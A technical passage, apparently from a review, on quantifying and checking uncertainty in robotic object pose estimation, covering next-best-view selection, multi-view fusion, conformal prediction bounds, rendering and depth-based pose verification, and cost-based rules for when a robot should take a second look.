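A new view is useful if the possible poses would look different from it. Suppose the two candidates place the handle on the far left and the far right of the mug's hidden side. A camera that moves to the left will show the handle in one case but not in the other, so one picture is enough to tell them apart. Moving the camera closer along the same line doesn't help, because the handle would stay hidden in both cases. *Imagine then Verify* (2026) scores each view by how much it should reduce the entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is divided among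 the candidates, and takes into account how far the camera has to move. If the probability is divided 60:40, the entropy is 0.97 bits, and the view from the left would reduce it to zero.

*ActivePose* (2025) adds a check on whether a new view is needed. A vision-language model, a network that interprets images and text together, estimates the probability that the current view is ambiguous. If this probability exceeds a threshold, the program samples camera positions near the object, discards those the arm cannot reach, scores the rest and moves the camera to the best one.

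Jin and colleagues choose the view that should leave the smallest spread among the sampled rotations. They set this up on a real arm with a wrist-mounted camera but give no figures for how much the chosen views helped. Spread is also a questionable target because the sampled rotations of a plain cylinder will vary widely whatever the viewpoint, so a robot that waits for the spread to shrink will keep looking indefinitely. The program has to treat equivalent poses as one, or stop when the chance of a successful grasp is high enough, as in the experiment by Naik and colleagues with eight camera positions.

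Inside a bin, the robot has fewer options because the walls block many views and restrict the arm. The 2025 system for the injection-device parts used no second view. If it was not certain of the pose of any part in the bin, the robot picked one up, flipped it at random, and looked again. It needed 20 grasps to insert the second part correctly ten times, and it made no wrong insertions. The existing system, which made a single pose estimate and then checked it with a second camera and a fixture, needed 18 grasps and made eight wrong insertions.

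Flipping parts takes time, so Hagelskjær added a second view in the July 2026 bin-picking framework. He chose the camera position by hand, 30° from the first, looking in through an opening at the front of the bin. When the view from above leaves the pose uncertain, the program estimates a second distribution from the new position and multiplies the two:

p(pose given both images) ∝ p(pose given image 1) × p(pose given image 2)

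If two views each give 80% probability to the same end of the part, multiplying their probabilities gives 0.64 for that end and 0.04 for the other, which normalise to 94% and 6%. A pose with zero probability in either view has zero probability in the combined result.

The second view reduced the average number of grasps per insertion from 2.25 to 2.05, or about eight fewer grasps over the 40 insertions in each test. Both versions used the empty tray described earlier and placed every part correctly. The gain is modest for a fixed camera position, and 40 insertions are too few to measure it precisely. Combining several images can improve accuracy much more. The thesis *Reliable Object Pose Estimation* reports that one method for doing this reduced pose errors by 80% to 91%.

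Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the two images are independent given the pose and neither pose was more likely beforehand. Like the networks in an ensemble, two views can share an error, for example from a faulty 3D model. If the second view in the example only repeats the first one's mistake, the probability should stay at 80%, but multiplying raises it to 94%. A third view with the same error would raise it to 98%, close to the 99% at which the 2025 system accepts a pose.

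## Can the pose error be bounded with a guarantee?

A robot that accepts a pose at 99% probability relies on that probability being right, and none of the methods described so far ensures that it is. Conformal prediction uses errors measured on held-out examples to build a set of answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. This guarantee holds for any network, however inaccurate, and any pattern of errors, as long as the held-out examples and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. A robot in daily use can easily break this condition.

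### How conformal prediction works

The method has four steps:

1. Choose a score that measures how badly a possible answer fits the network's output. For a distance estimate, the score can be the size of the error in millimetres.
2. Calculate the score of the true answer on n calibration examples, which the network did not train on.
3. Multiply n + 1 by the allowed error rate, round down to get a whole number k, and use the k-th largest score as the threshold.
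4. For a new image, output every answer that scores no higher than the threshold.

With 200 examples and an error rate of 10%, 201 × 0.1 = 20.1, so the threshold is the 20th largest score. If that score is 6 mm, the output for each new image is the estimated distance plus or minus 6 mm.

The guarantee comes from ranking the unknown score of the true answer for the new image together with the 200 calibration scores. If the examples are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 201 places. The output misses the truth only if the new score is above the 20th largest calibration score, which puts it among the 20 largest of the 201. The chance of that is 20/201, so coverage is 181/201, or just over 90%. The argument uses only ranks, so the errors need not follow a normal distribution.

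This figure is an average over all possible calibration sets. Yang and Pavone (2023), in *Object Pose Estimation with Statistical Guarantees*, explain that the coverage for a single set follows a beta distribution, in this case Beta(181, 20). Its mean is 0.90 and its standard deviation is about 0.02, so roughly one calibration set in 20 gives coverage below 0.864. With 1,000 examples, the standard deviation falls to just under 0.01.

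Guaranteeing a very low error rate requires many images with known poses. With n such images, if (n + 1) times the error rate is less than 1, no score can serve as the threshold, and the output has to include every possible answer. To guarantee a miss rate of at most 1 in 10,000 picks, an engineer would need at least 9,999 images.

The choice of score determines how useful the output is. Estimator A from the earlier example reports the same uncertainty for every pose, so its 90% range is always about ±8.2 mm. For estimator B, a sensible score is the error divided by the reported standard deviation. The threshold is then about 3.3, which gives ±3.3 mm on easy views and ±13.2 mm on hard ones. This corrects B's overconfidence even if nobody knows that its reported standard deviations are too small by a factor of two. But conformal prediction cannot make A distinguish good poses from bad ones.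 It also did not improve the estimates in SPIRIT, a system in which a person and software share control of a robot. Programs that monitor a task for anomalies can use the same kind of threshold to decide when to raise an alarm.

### From keypoints to a set of poses

Yang and Pavone applied conformal prediction to a network that outputs a heatmap for each keypoint. They scale each heatmap so that its values sum to 1. If q is the brightest pixel for a keypoint, p is its value and y is the keypoint's true location, the score of an image is

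score = maximum over all keypoints of p × ‖y − q‖

The score is high when the network is confident about a keypoint and wrong about it. The calibration images give a threshold τ, and each keypoint in a new image then gets a disc centred on its brightest pixel, with

radius = τ / p

For example, if τ is 1.5 pixels, a keypoint with a peak of 0.3 gets a disc with a 5-pixel radius, and one with a peak of 0.05 gets a disc with a 30-pixel radius. The calibration errors set the overall scale of the discs, and the network's confidence affects only their relative sizes.

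A pose is possible only if it places every keypoint of the 3D model inside its disc. The true pose places the keypoints at their true locations, so it is in the set of possible poses exactly when every disc contains its true keypoint. A 90% guarantee that all the discs contain their keypoints is therefore also a 90% guarantee that the set contains the true pose. In the ensemble experiment by Wursthorn and colleagues, by contrast, calibration got worse between the network's output and the final pose.

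The set of possible poses has an irregular shape, so the program summarises it with an average pose and a worst-case error. To find the average, it repeatedly picks three keypoints, draws a random point in each of their discs and solves for the pose. It keeps each pose that places all the keypoints inside their discs, then averages the poses it kept. It typically keeps about 100 poses from 1,000 attempts.

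The worst-case error is the largest distance from the average pose to any pose in the set. Yang and Pavone bound it by solving a convex relaxation, a simpler problem that allows every pose in the set and some additional solutions. The additional solutions can raise the maximum but not lower it. An ordinary search could stop at a local peak and report too small a value, but a convex problem of this kind has no local peaks below its maximum, so the result is a safe upper bound.

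Yang and Pavone calibrated the method on 200 images from LM-O and tested it on all 1,214, including those 200. For all eight objects, the sets contained the true pose about as often as intended, generally within five percentage points of the 90% or 60% target. Coverage was similar when a detector cropped the images, because the calibration scores then included the effects of the detector's mistakes. Reusing the calibration images made the test somewhat favorable, because about 90% coverage on them is automatic when the target is 90%. The test was also limited to images of the same table.

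Many of the error bounds were reasonably tight, but some rotation bounds reached 180°, the largest angle possible, and so ruled out nothing. Yang and Pavone trace these mainly to the egg carton, which looks nearly the same after a half turn. The dataset's annotators apparently labelled its orientation inconsistently. Conformal prediction counts labelling mistakes as pose errors, so the carton's discs were about ten times as large as those of the other objects. Yang and Pavone see this as an advantage because the large bound alerts the user. A robot that refused every pose with such a bound would avoid a blind grasp, but it would rarely pick up the carton.

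The bounds are also slow to compute, taking about 8 seconds each. A looser relaxation took about 0.1 seconds, but at the 90% level it never gave a rotation bound below 100°.

### A bound shaped like the error

Yang and Pavone bound the position error by a single distance, which describes a sphere around the estimate. But in the earlier example with a single colour camera, a one-pixel error meant 1.3 mm sideways and 10.7 mm along the line of sight. A sphere that covers both has a radius of 10.7 mm and 64 times the volume of an ellipsoid fitted to the error in each direction. If a gripper descends along the line of sight with 5 mm of clearance on each side, the ellipsoid shows that the fingers will clear the object, but the sphere is too wide to rule out a collision.

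Shaikewitz, Georgiou and Carlone (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Visual Object Pose Estimation*, compute such an ellipsoid with the SLUE method. SLUE starts from a square around each detected keypoint and searches for a small ellipsoid that encloses every pose consistent with the squares. The ellipsoid covers position and rotation together and is centred on an ordinary PnP estimate.

Let x be the list of numbers that describe a pose. The program writes each limit set by the squares as g(x) ≤ 0, each condition for a valid rotation as h(x) = 0, and the ellipsoid as e(x) ≤ 0. It then looks for weights λ, none of them negative, and μ, of either sign, such that for every x

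e(x) ≤ sum of λ × g(x) + sum of μ × h(x)

For any pose consistent with the squares, each g(x) is at most zero and each h(x) is zero, so the right-hand side is at most zero. Therefore e(x) is too, which means the pose is inside the ellipsoid. The program finds the smallest ellipsoid for which it can find such weights. A slower version lets the weights vary with x, which usually gives a tighter fit.

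On LM-O, YCB-V and CAST (a drone's video of a remote-controlled car), SLUE's position bounds were several orders of magnitude smaller in volume than those from Yang and Pavone's method. The slower of SLUE's two versions gave rotation bounds about as good as the older method's. On LM-O, the fast version took 39 milliseconds per image and the slower one took 548, compared with 238 and 3,671 for a new implementation of the older method. However, the fast version's bounds can be very loose in depth. In one image of the toy duck, its ellipsoid stretched back to the camera.

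With a depth camera, a program can match 3D points to 3D points. *Provably Guaranteed Polytopic Uncertainty Quantification for SLAM* (Zeng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) bounds the pose in this case with a polytope, a shape with flat faces. In six simulated trials, the polytope contained all 1,000 poses sampled from the true set of possible poses. CLOSURE is an older method that approximates the set from the inside by sampling, and its approximation contained between 10% and 87% of them. An approximation from the inside can describe typical errors well, but it does not keep the guarantee.

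These bounds describe the pose relative to the camera, but the robot needs the pose relative to its arm. Zeng and colleagues show that maximum rotation errors add when two poses are chained. If the part's rotation relative to the camera is within 5° of the estimate, and the camera's rotation relative to the arm is within 1°, then the part's rotation relative to the arm is within 6°. A guaranteed error budget therefore has to use the full sum of the errors, which was 18.9 mm in the bracket example, instead of the more typical 11 mm.

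### Ten bounds at 90% are not one bound at 90%

Shaikewitz and colleagues write that, contrary to Yang and Pavone, the true pose is generally less likely to be covered than each keypoint is. Both papers are right about their own procedures. Yang and Pavone calibrate one score per image, that of the worst keypoint, so every disc contains its keypoint in 90% of images. Shaikewitz and colleagues calibrate each keypoint separately, so different keypoints can fall outside their squares in different images.

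For ten keypoints calibrated separately at 90%, the chance that all ten bounds hold depends on how the failures coincide.

| Failures of the ten keypoints | Chance that all ten bounds hold |
|---|---|
| Never two in the same image | 0% |
| Independent | 35% |
| Always all together | 90% |

The first row is the worst case. Each keypoint fails in 10% of images, and if no two keypoints fail in the same image, every image contains a failure. Calibrating each keypoint separately guarantees only that the share of images with a failure is no higher than this limit, called the union bound.

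Shaikewitz and colleagues measured how often the bounds held in practice, with each keypoint calibrated at 90%.

| Dataset | Single keypoint in its square | True pose consistent with all squares | True pose in the fast ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAST | 90.9% | 56.5% | 86.5% |
| LM-O | 90.7% | 68.5% | 91.1% |
| YCB-V | 93.0% | 72.9% | 90.9% |

On CAST, which has seven keypoints, all the squares would be correct in about 48% of images if keypoints failed independently. The measured figure was 56.5%, which suggests that the failures partly coincide. The ellipsoid contains the true pose more often because it also encloses many poses that the squares rule out. Shaikewitz and colleagues call its coverage of around 90% a coincidence. When they calibrated the keypoints at 60%, the ellipsoid contained the true pose in only 20% to 46% of images.

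The two methods could be combined, because SLUE accepts any bounds on the keypoints, including ones from Yang and Pavone's worst-keypoint score. The squares would have to be larger, about 1.4 times as wide for ten keypoints with independent, normally distributed errors. The published ellipsoids are therefore smaller than ones with a true 90% guarantee would be.

### An average over many images

Even with joint calibration, the 90% guarantee applies to average coverage over images, not to each image. If half of a robot's views are easy and half are hard, 99% coverage on the easy ones and 81% on the hard ones satisfies it.

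The guarantee can also fail for the grasps a robot chooses to attempt. Out of 1,000 images, about 100 sets miss the true pose. If the robot attempts only the 200 grasps with the smallest sets, all 100 misses could be among them, which would reduce coverage to 50%. An overconfident network makes this more likely, because it produces small sets for some of its worst pose estimates. One solution is to fix the rule for attempting a grasp in advance and then calibrate only on images that pass it. For example, the rule could require every heatmap peak to exceed a certain value.

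Video makes poor calibration data. At 30 frames per second, 200 consecutive frames cover less than seven seconds and show almost the same view, so they provide little information about other views. Yang and Pavone recommend dividing the possible viewpoints into equal regions and taking at most one image from each. For CAST, Shaikewitz and colleagues drew 200 calibration frames at random from the video they also used for testing. This makes the frames exchangeable, but the result applies only to the rest of that recording and is little evidence about a flight on another day.

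Misses can also cluster. If low sun causes reflections for an hour each afternoon, a robot might miss most of its picks during that hour and still have 90% coverage over the week.

### New lighting or a new factory

Zeng and colleagues explain that exchangeability holds when the calibration and test data come from the same sensor, software and environment. Even badly wrong matches are acceptable if they are equally common in both sets. Moving to a new factory or changing a lamp can break exchangeability.

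Real images with known poses are unavailable in orbit, so engineers have to calibrate spacecraft pose estimators on computer-generated ones. In *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*, Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026) measured how much this weakens the guarantee. They trained and calibrated a keypoint network on synthetic images, using Yang and Pavone's score, and tested it on 9,531 laboratory photographs of a spacecraft model. Some photographs were taken in soft light and others under a strong lamp that imitated the sun.

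The pose set can fail in two ways. Sometimes no pose fits all the discs, so the set is empty and the robot can tell that something is wrong. In a silent failure, the set looks normal but excludes the true pose. The table gives the results for a 90% target.

| Photographs | Calibration images | True pose covered | Empty set | Silent failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft light | Synthetic | 80.4% | 11.6% | 8.0% |
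| Soft light | Synthetic, made to look real | 93.6% | 3.5% | 2.9% |
| Strong lamp | Synthetic | 66.0% | 15.9% | 18.1% |
| Strong lamp | Synthetic, made to look real | 92.9% | 4.2% | 2.9% |

With ordinary synthetic images and an 80% target, coverage under the strong lamp was only 10.6%.

For the rows marked "made to look real", Chenni and colleagues used CycleGAN, a network that changes an image's style. They trained it on synthetic images and on photographs without pose labels. Changing the lighting and texture of a synthetic image leaves the spacecraft where it was, so the known pose remains correct. Using these images restored coverage but made the discs much larger. In two example photographs, the typical radius grew from about 11 pixels to between 86 and 111. The researchers also trained CycleGAN on the same photographs they used for testing, which a real mission could not do.

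This repair has no formal guarantee. Coverage is at least

1 − error rate − d

where d is the total variation distance between the calibration scores and the scores in actual use, meaning the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions give to any event. If d is 0.15, a 90% target guarantees only 75%. Measuring d requires images with known poses from the new site. In a factory, an engineer who has such images can simply recalibrate with them.

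Another approach is to decide in advance how large a change the sets must withstand. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tests this on image classification. As noise in the images increased, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell from 87% to 50%. A version that allowed for a limited change kept its guarantee under mild noise, but the guarantee no longer applied once the change exceeded the limit. Raising the limit makes the sets larger, and nobody knows beforehand how much the next site will differ.

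Other methods use knowledge of what has changed. *CP²* (Van der Linden, Timans and Bekkers, 2025) handles rotated or flipped inputs by estimating the input's pose and using it in the conformal procedure. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (Marques and Berenson, 2026) uses data from similar-looking places to calibrate predictions of a robot's motion in a new place. It needs no data from the new place itself, but it depends on similar-looking places behaving alike, and a slippery floor can look the same as one that isn't slippery.

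### Objects with more than one possible pose

Shaikewitz and colleagues note that SLUE does not capture symmetry. An ellipsoid that contains both tilts of the distant marker, +30° and −30°, also contains every tilt in between. The researchers left the egg carton out of their LM-O tests and a symmetric bowl out of their YCB-V tests.

Yang and Pavone's set of possible poses can consist of separate regions, but their worst-case bound reduces it to one distance. On a box that looks the same after a half turn, the keypoint network also cannot distinguish opposite corners, so half of its confident detections may be on the wrong side. The calibration threshold then has to be large enough to cover the whole box.

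A different score could avoid this, because conformal prediction works with any score. For a fully symmetric part, the score can be the smallest error across the part's symmetries, as in the BOP competition. For a mug with a hidden handle, the score can be based on the probability that a pose distribution assigns to the true pose. The resulting set could contain two separate groups of poses, and the robot could look for a grasp that works for both.

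### When the part touches something

Contact changes the size and shape of the uncertainty. A peg moving through the air can drift in any direction, but a peg resting against a wall can only slide along it. A single threshold for both situations is too small in the air and too large at the wall.

In *Particle-Based Conformal Prediction for Contact-Aware Uncertainty Calibration in Stratified Configuration Spaces*, Marques, Popov and Berenson (2026) calibrate the two situations separately. Their method, CaPTURe, predicts where a robot or part will be after its next motion. A simulator generates several possible outcomes, and the score is the distance from the true outcome to one of the nearest simulated ones. A decision tree groups the calibration examples by position, motion and type of contact, and each group gets its own threshold. Because the next type of contact is unknown, CaPTURe builds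 a region for every possible type and combines the regions.

This was tested in a simulation where a robot arm inserted a peg 7.986 mm wide into a 9.000 mm hole. The arm moved 1.5 times as far as its planning model predicted, with added random disturbances. The table shows how often 90% regions contained the peg's next position and the success rate from 50 starting positions. PCP and LUCCa are earlier conformal methods. LUCCa adapts its threshold to the robot's position and motion, but not to the type of contact that follows.

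| Method | Coverage in the air | Coverage with one point touching | Successful insertions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | not measured | not measured | 14% |
| PCP | 83.1% | 96.7% | 48% |
| LUCCa | 83.8% | 96.6% | 48% |
| CaPTURe | 91.0% | 90.1% | 78% |

Overall coverage was about 90% for all three conformal methods, so an engineer who checked only the average would have missed the difference.

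However, correct coverage did not ensure success. A variant of CaPTURe that measured the distance to the nearest simulated outcome had coverage above 90% in every contact type tested, but inserted the peg in only 20% of trials. Marques and colleagues found that this variant's regions were less smooth, which made it harder for the planner to choose a good motion.

The guarantee applies to one motion at a time, because the predictions for later steps depend on earlier ones and are no longer exchangeable with the calibration data. Calibration for the peg task also took 70,000 simulated motions, which would be slow to collect on a real arm. CaPTURe also assumes the robot knows exactly where the peg and the hole are. The peg has only about 0.5 mm of clearance on each side, so a pose error of 1 mm would give the planner the wrong position for the hole.

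## How can a robot catch a wrong pose before it moves?

A robot can check an estimated pose against the camera image before it moves. If the pose is correct, a rendering of the object's 3D model in that pose should match the image. This check works with any pose estimator and does not depend on the estimator's own confidence.

A perfect pose check would have caught only about half of the failures reported in *FOCI Policy* (2026), which describes a robot that uses FoundationPose to arrange objects. The paper attributes 54% of 26 failed trials to pose errors, 27% to motion planning and 19% to unstable grasps. The poses were least reliable for small, thin, symmetric or partly hidden objects.

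### Comparing outlines

MaskVal, the method of Quentin and Goehring, draws the object's model in the estimated pose and compares the area it covers with the area that the detection network marked as the object:

overlap = pixels in both areas / pixels in at least one of them

uncertainty = 1 − overlap

Suppose the detected area has 10,000 pixels, the drawn area has 9,500, and they share 8,800. Together they cover 10,000 + 9,500 − 8,800 = 10,700 pixels, so the overlap is 8,800 / 10,700 = 0.82 and the uncertainty is 1 − 0.82 = 0.18. In the robot tests, the threshold for one of the parts was 0.2, so the robot would grasp that part at this uncertainty. If less than 80% of the object lies inside the picture, the program also multiplies the overlap by that share.

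The check adds little computation because many estimators already start by outlining the object. Quentin and Goehring applied it to GDR-Net, which uses only colour images, and trained every network on synthetic images alone. Their test objects were two car parts, a shiny antenna cover and an interior handle.

The researchers first compared MaskVal with ADD disagreement between two copies of GDR-Net on 10,000 synthetic images per part. With MaskVal, the rank correlation between uncertainty and actual error was 0.72 for antennas and 0.70 for handles, compared with 0.58 and 0.56 with ADD disagreement. MaskVal also rejected fewer good poses when they set both methods so that 99% of accepted poses were accurate enough.

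In the second test, a robot arm moved parts from a conveyor belt to a container. For each part and method, it made five runs with eight parts each and had 20 seconds per part. The robot had three possible responses to a pose estimate:

- If the uncertainty was at or below the grasp threshold, it grasped the part.
- If the uncertainty was above that threshold but no higher than 0.6, it moved the camera to a position based on the estimated pose and took another picture.
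- If the uncertainty was above 0.6, it continued its search.

Quentin and Goehring set the grasp threshold at 0.2 for antennas and 0.55 for handles. They chose these values on the synthetic images, aiming for 99% of accepted poses to have a maximum point distance of at most 15 mm. In the table, precision is the share of attempts that placed the part correctly, and recall is the share of parts that the robot placed in time.

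| | No check | ADD disagreement | MaskVal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handles, precision | 61.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Handles, recall | 50.0% | 70.0% | 72.5% |
| Antennas, precision | 90.0% | 96.0% | 97.5% |
| Antennas, recall | 82.5% | 50.0% | 100% |

MaskVal raised recall even though it refused doubtful poses. Without a check, the robot lost a lot of time reaching into empty space.

A recall of 72.5% corresponds to 29 of 40 handles. With no failures in 29 attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%. The advantage over ADD disagreement is one part for handles and about 20 for antennas. There were also fewer runs without a check, so the first column is the least certain.

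Small errors greatly reduce the overlap of thin parts, so the threshold of 0.55 for handles, which accepts an overlap of only 45%, is less lax than it looks. If the program draws a strip 20 mm wide 7 mm too far to one side, the overlap is 13/27, or 48%. Because the threshold is high, the robot took another picture of a handle only if the uncertainty fell in the narrow range between 0.55 and 0.6.

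### What an outline cannot show

Comparing outlines is a poor way to detect errors in distance. If an object is 600 mm from the camera and the estimate places it 15 mm too far away, the drawing is smaller than the real outline by a factor of 600/615 in both width and height. The overlap is then about 95% and the uncertainty is 0.05, well below either threshold. A sideways error of 15 mm on a square part 100 mm wide gives an overlap of 85/115, or 74%, and the robot would refuse the pose at a threshold of 0.2. The distance error would have to reach 71 mm before the uncertainty rose to 0.2, even if the detected outline were perfect.

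Estimators that use only colour images also make their largest errors in distance. In *Industrial Application of 6D Pose Estimation for Robotic Manipulation*, Quentin, Knoll and Goehring (2023) tested GDR-Net on the same robot setup without a check. When trained on synthetic images, GDR-Net had an average error for handles of 24.9 mm in distance and about 7 mm in each sideways direction. It usually estimated that the handles were higher than they were, so the gripper closed on empty space and the robot placed none of the 40 handles.

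If the estimated pose of a handle 300 mm from the camera had a distance error of 24.9 mm, the overlap would still be about 84%, so MaskVal would accept the pose. In the tests with MaskVal, however, the gripper no longer reached into empty space, so the rejected poses probably had much larger distance errors, or sideways and rotation errors as well.

A depth camera can cover this blind spot. *A Correct-and-Certify Approach to Self-Supervise Object Pose Estimators* (Shi, Talak and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that accepts a pose only if it passes two tests. The model drawn at the estimated pose must cover nearly all of the detected area, and at least 90% of the measured 3D points on the object must lie within a set distance of the model's surface. If that distance is 5 mm, a flat surface estimated 15 mm too far away fails the second test.

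Their outline test divides the shared area by the detected area alone, which makes it more tolerant of hidden parts. If another object hides 30% of a part and the detector marks only the visible portion, a perfect pose has an overlap of 0.7 under MaskVal's formula, and a threshold of 0.2 would reject it. Under their formula, the same pose scores 1.0. However, a part drawn much too close to the camera also scores 1.0, because its oversized drawing covers the whole detected area, so the depth test is essential to this version.

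The two tests have no formal guarantee, because real outlines include some pixels from neighbouring objects. The researchers used them to select poses for further training and found that the tests identified good estimates well in practice.

The depth test also requires correct depth readings. In the 2023 study from BMW, an estimator that combined colour and depth succeeded in only 60.8% of its attempts on the shiny antennas after training on synthetic data. The researchers observed that it did especially badly when the depth image was wrong. Such errors could also make a depth test reject correct poses of those antennas.

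A wrong pose can also match both the outline and the depth data. If a mug's handle is out of sight, every pose with the handle behind the mug passes the check. *Certifiable 3D Object Pose Estimation* (2022) therefore requires both that the pose fit the data and that the data contain enough information to determine a single pose.

Colour can show details of a pose that shape does not, such as which way a can's label faces. *Self-supervised 6D Object Pose Estimation for Robot Manipulation* (2019) describes a system that renders the object in colour at the estimated pose, then uses a network to convert both the rendering and the photograph into lists of numbers. It rejects the pose if the two lists differ too much, or if the rendered depths are too far from the measured ones.

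All these checks compare the pose with an outline from another network, which can also be wrong. In the 2023 study, the outline detector scored 85.2 out of 100 on real antennas when its training images were real, but 39.5 when they were synthetic. If the detector outlines the wrong object and the estimator fits the model to that outline, the check may miss the error. *Prior Availability in Industrial Visual Sim-to-Real* (2026), a review of industrial vision, lists hidden parts, plain surfaces, symmetry, reflective materials and clutter as conditions that weaken these checks. It also warns that a careful comparison may take too long on a production line.

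### Checking whether the keypoints fit together

Estimators that use keypoints allow a faster check that doesn't require rendering the object. If one predicted keypoint is badly wrong, no pose fits them all, so the estimated pose places some keypoints away from where the network predicted them.

Chan combines these gaps with the distances between pairs of keypoints and the network's confidence scores. A logistic regression turns them into a probability that the rotation error exceeds a limit, as in the earlier test of the scores alone. The table shows how often each signal gave a stronger warning for a pose beyond the limit than for one within it, averaged over the eight objects in LM-O.

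| Warning signal | Limit of 5° | Limit of 10° |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest keypoint score | 66.3% | 79.6% |
| Spread of poses from Yang and Pavone's discs | 71.2% | 81.9% |
| Outline comparison | 77.7% | 86.2% |
| All keypoint scores | 79.8% | 88.5% |
| Keypoint scores, gaps and distances | 83.0% | 90.5% |

The geometry check adds only two or three percentage points to what the combined keypoint scores achieve, but it also adds little time, raising the total per image from 330 to 374 milliseconds. The total rises to 1,220 milliseconds when the program also draws the object and compares outlines.

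This check can miss errors that shift all the keypoints together. If every keypoint is 10 pixels too far to the left, they still fit a single pose almost perfectly. Chan considers only rotation errors, on the grounds that a good detection usually keeps the translation error small. This is a serious omission for grasping, since translation errors predicted failure better than rotation errors in most of the simulated grasps described earlier.

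### Finding out why a pose is wrong

A robot that can identify the cause of a failed pose estimate can choose a suitable remedy. Schneider, Shi and colleagues built a system that does this in *Tracing Back Error Sources to Explain and Mitigate Pose Estimation Failures* (March 2026). The system estimates poses with ICP, which needs no graphics processor but depends on a good initial guess.

A small network first predicts whether the grasp will succeed. Its inputs are the estimated pose and several measures of how well the object model aligns with the measured points, such as the share of model points within 1 cm and 2 cm of a measured point. The researchers trained it on the outcomes of 252 real grasps and tested it on 108 others, and it was right 80.5% of the time. In simulation, a version that predicted whether the pose error (ADD) exceeded a threshold was right in 92% of cases.

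If the network predicts failure, a second network examines the measured points and names one of three causes. It was right in 83.8% of cases on 50 real recordings of objects that were not in its training set. Each cause has its own remedy:

- For a bad initial guess, the program runs ICP from many other starting poses and keeps the result with the best overlap.
- For depth noise, another network reconstructs the rough shape of the object from the distorted points, and ICP runs again.
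- For a hidden object, the robot moves the camera on its wrist to a clearer view.

The researchers then created 20 real scenes for each cause. They placed objects far from the expected pose, partly wrapped them in aluminium foil to disturb the depth camera, or put something in front of them. The table gives the share of successful grasps.

| Cause | ICP alone | ICP with checks and remedies | FoundationPose |
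|---|---|---|---|
| Bad initial guess | 0% | 55% | 85% |
| Depth noise | 15% | 80% | 30% |
| Hidden object | 10% | 70% | 70% |

The paper gives overall success rates of 60% for the system and 61.7% for FoundationPose. The FoundationPose column matches its reported average, but the system's column averages 68.3%, so at least one of the system's figures must be wrong. Either way, a simple estimator with checks did about as well overall as a far more complex one.

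With 20 scenes per cause, the only clear difference is for depth noise, at 16 successes against 6. If the two methods were equally good, a gap as large as the one for bad initial guesses (11 against 17) would still occur about 8% of the time. FoundationPose also needs no initial guess, so bad guesses don't affect it.

The noise test probably favours the system. The researchers trained the reconstruction network partly on real examples of distorted points, while FoundationPose had no comparable training. Foil also changes an object's appearance, which may put FoundationPose at a further disadvantage because it compares its drawings with the colour image as well as the depth image.

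ICP's speed advantage is more certain. It took 0.06 seconds per pose on an ordinary processor, compared with 1.36 seconds for FoundationPose on a graphics processor, and used about a thirty-eighth of the energy. These figures exclude the remedies, so the system saves time only if most poses don't need one.

### When is a second look worth the time?

All these checks need a threshold, and the right threshold depends on what mistakes cost. Suppose a failed grasp costs 60 seconds, and a second look costs 2 seconds and always settles whether the pose is right. If p is the chance that the grasp fails, grasping immediately costs 60p seconds on average, while looking again costs 2 seconds whatever p is. The robot should therefore grasp immediately only if 60p is less than 2, which means p must be below 1 in 30. In general,

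grasp immediately if p < cost of a second look / cost of a failed grasp

If the second look prevents only half of the failures, it saves 30p seconds on average, and the limit rises to 1 in 15. If it prevents all of them, and each would have been a collision that stops the line for half an hour, the limit drops to 1 in 900.

Sometimes a second look does not help, and the robot has to choose between grasping and abstaining. If leaving the part for a person takes 20 seconds, the robot should grasp when 60p is less than 20, or p is below 1 in 3. This limit is ten times higher than the 1 in 30 limit for looking again because abstaining takes ten times as long.

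The rule also shows why accuracy is a poor measure of a failure detector. In an invented example where 20 of 100 planned grasps would fail, a cautious detector raises many more false alarms than an accurate one.

| Policy | Failures caught | False alarms | Accuracy | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never look again | 0 of 20 | 0 | 80% | 1,200 s |
| Accurate detector | 15 of 20 | 5 | 90% | 340 s |
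| Always look again | 20 of 20 | 80 | 20% | 200 s |
| Cautious detector | 19 of 20 | 40 | 59% | 178 s |

The robot loses 300 seconds to the five failures that the accurate detector misses and another 40 seconds to its 20 warnings. It would lose less time if it ignored this detector and looked twice at every part. The cautious detector is wrong far more often but loses the least time, because a missed failure takes as much time as 30 unnecessary looks. The 80.5% accuracy that Schneider and colleagues report is therefore not enough to show whether their predictor would save time in a given factory.

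The rule requires the probability that the grasp will fail, but a MaskVal uncertainty of 0.18 does not mean an 18% chance of failure. To get that probability, an engineer has to measure how often grasps fail at each level of uncertainty or train a predictor on grasp outcomes, as Joyce and colleagues did. Chan's regression outputs probabilities that match the observed frequencies fairly well, but they are the probabilities of rotation errors above a limit, not of failed grasps.

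Confirming a low failure rate takes many trials. Showing with 95% confidence that accepted grasps fail less than once in 30 attempts requires about 90 attempts without a failure, so the 29 handles in the MaskVal experiment are too few to show this. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 900 takes about 2,700 attempts without a failure.

### Low uncertainty does not make an input familiar

Measured failure rates apply only to inputs like those in the trials, so engineers also want a warning when an input is unlike the training data, or out-of-distribution. A low predicted variance doesn't show that an input is familiar. In the drone study by Jantos and colleagues, the predicted variance mostly followed the distance to the object. A network like that would probably predict a small variance for any nearby object, including a polished part unlike anything in its training images.

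Predicted variance may grow on unfamiliar inputs, but too slowly to keep up with the error. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026), a paper on estimating the pose of people near a robot, reports that errors in unseen situations tend to grow faster than the predicted uncertainty. Its system therefore includes a separate detector for unfamiliar images.

Dolgov (2026), in *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification*, trained a deliberately simple pose network on synthetic satellite images and calibrated its 90% regions on other synthetic images. He then tested it on the laboratory photographs that Chenni and colleagues also used. The distances to the satellite were similar in the synthetic images and the photographs, so the added difficulty came from the images' appearance. The table shows the average rotation error of one version of the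 network and the range of coverage across the four versions he tested. Random guessing would give an average rotation error of 126°.

| Test images | Average rotation error | Coverage of 90% regions |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 18° | about 90% |
| Photographs in soft light | 67° | 21–38% |
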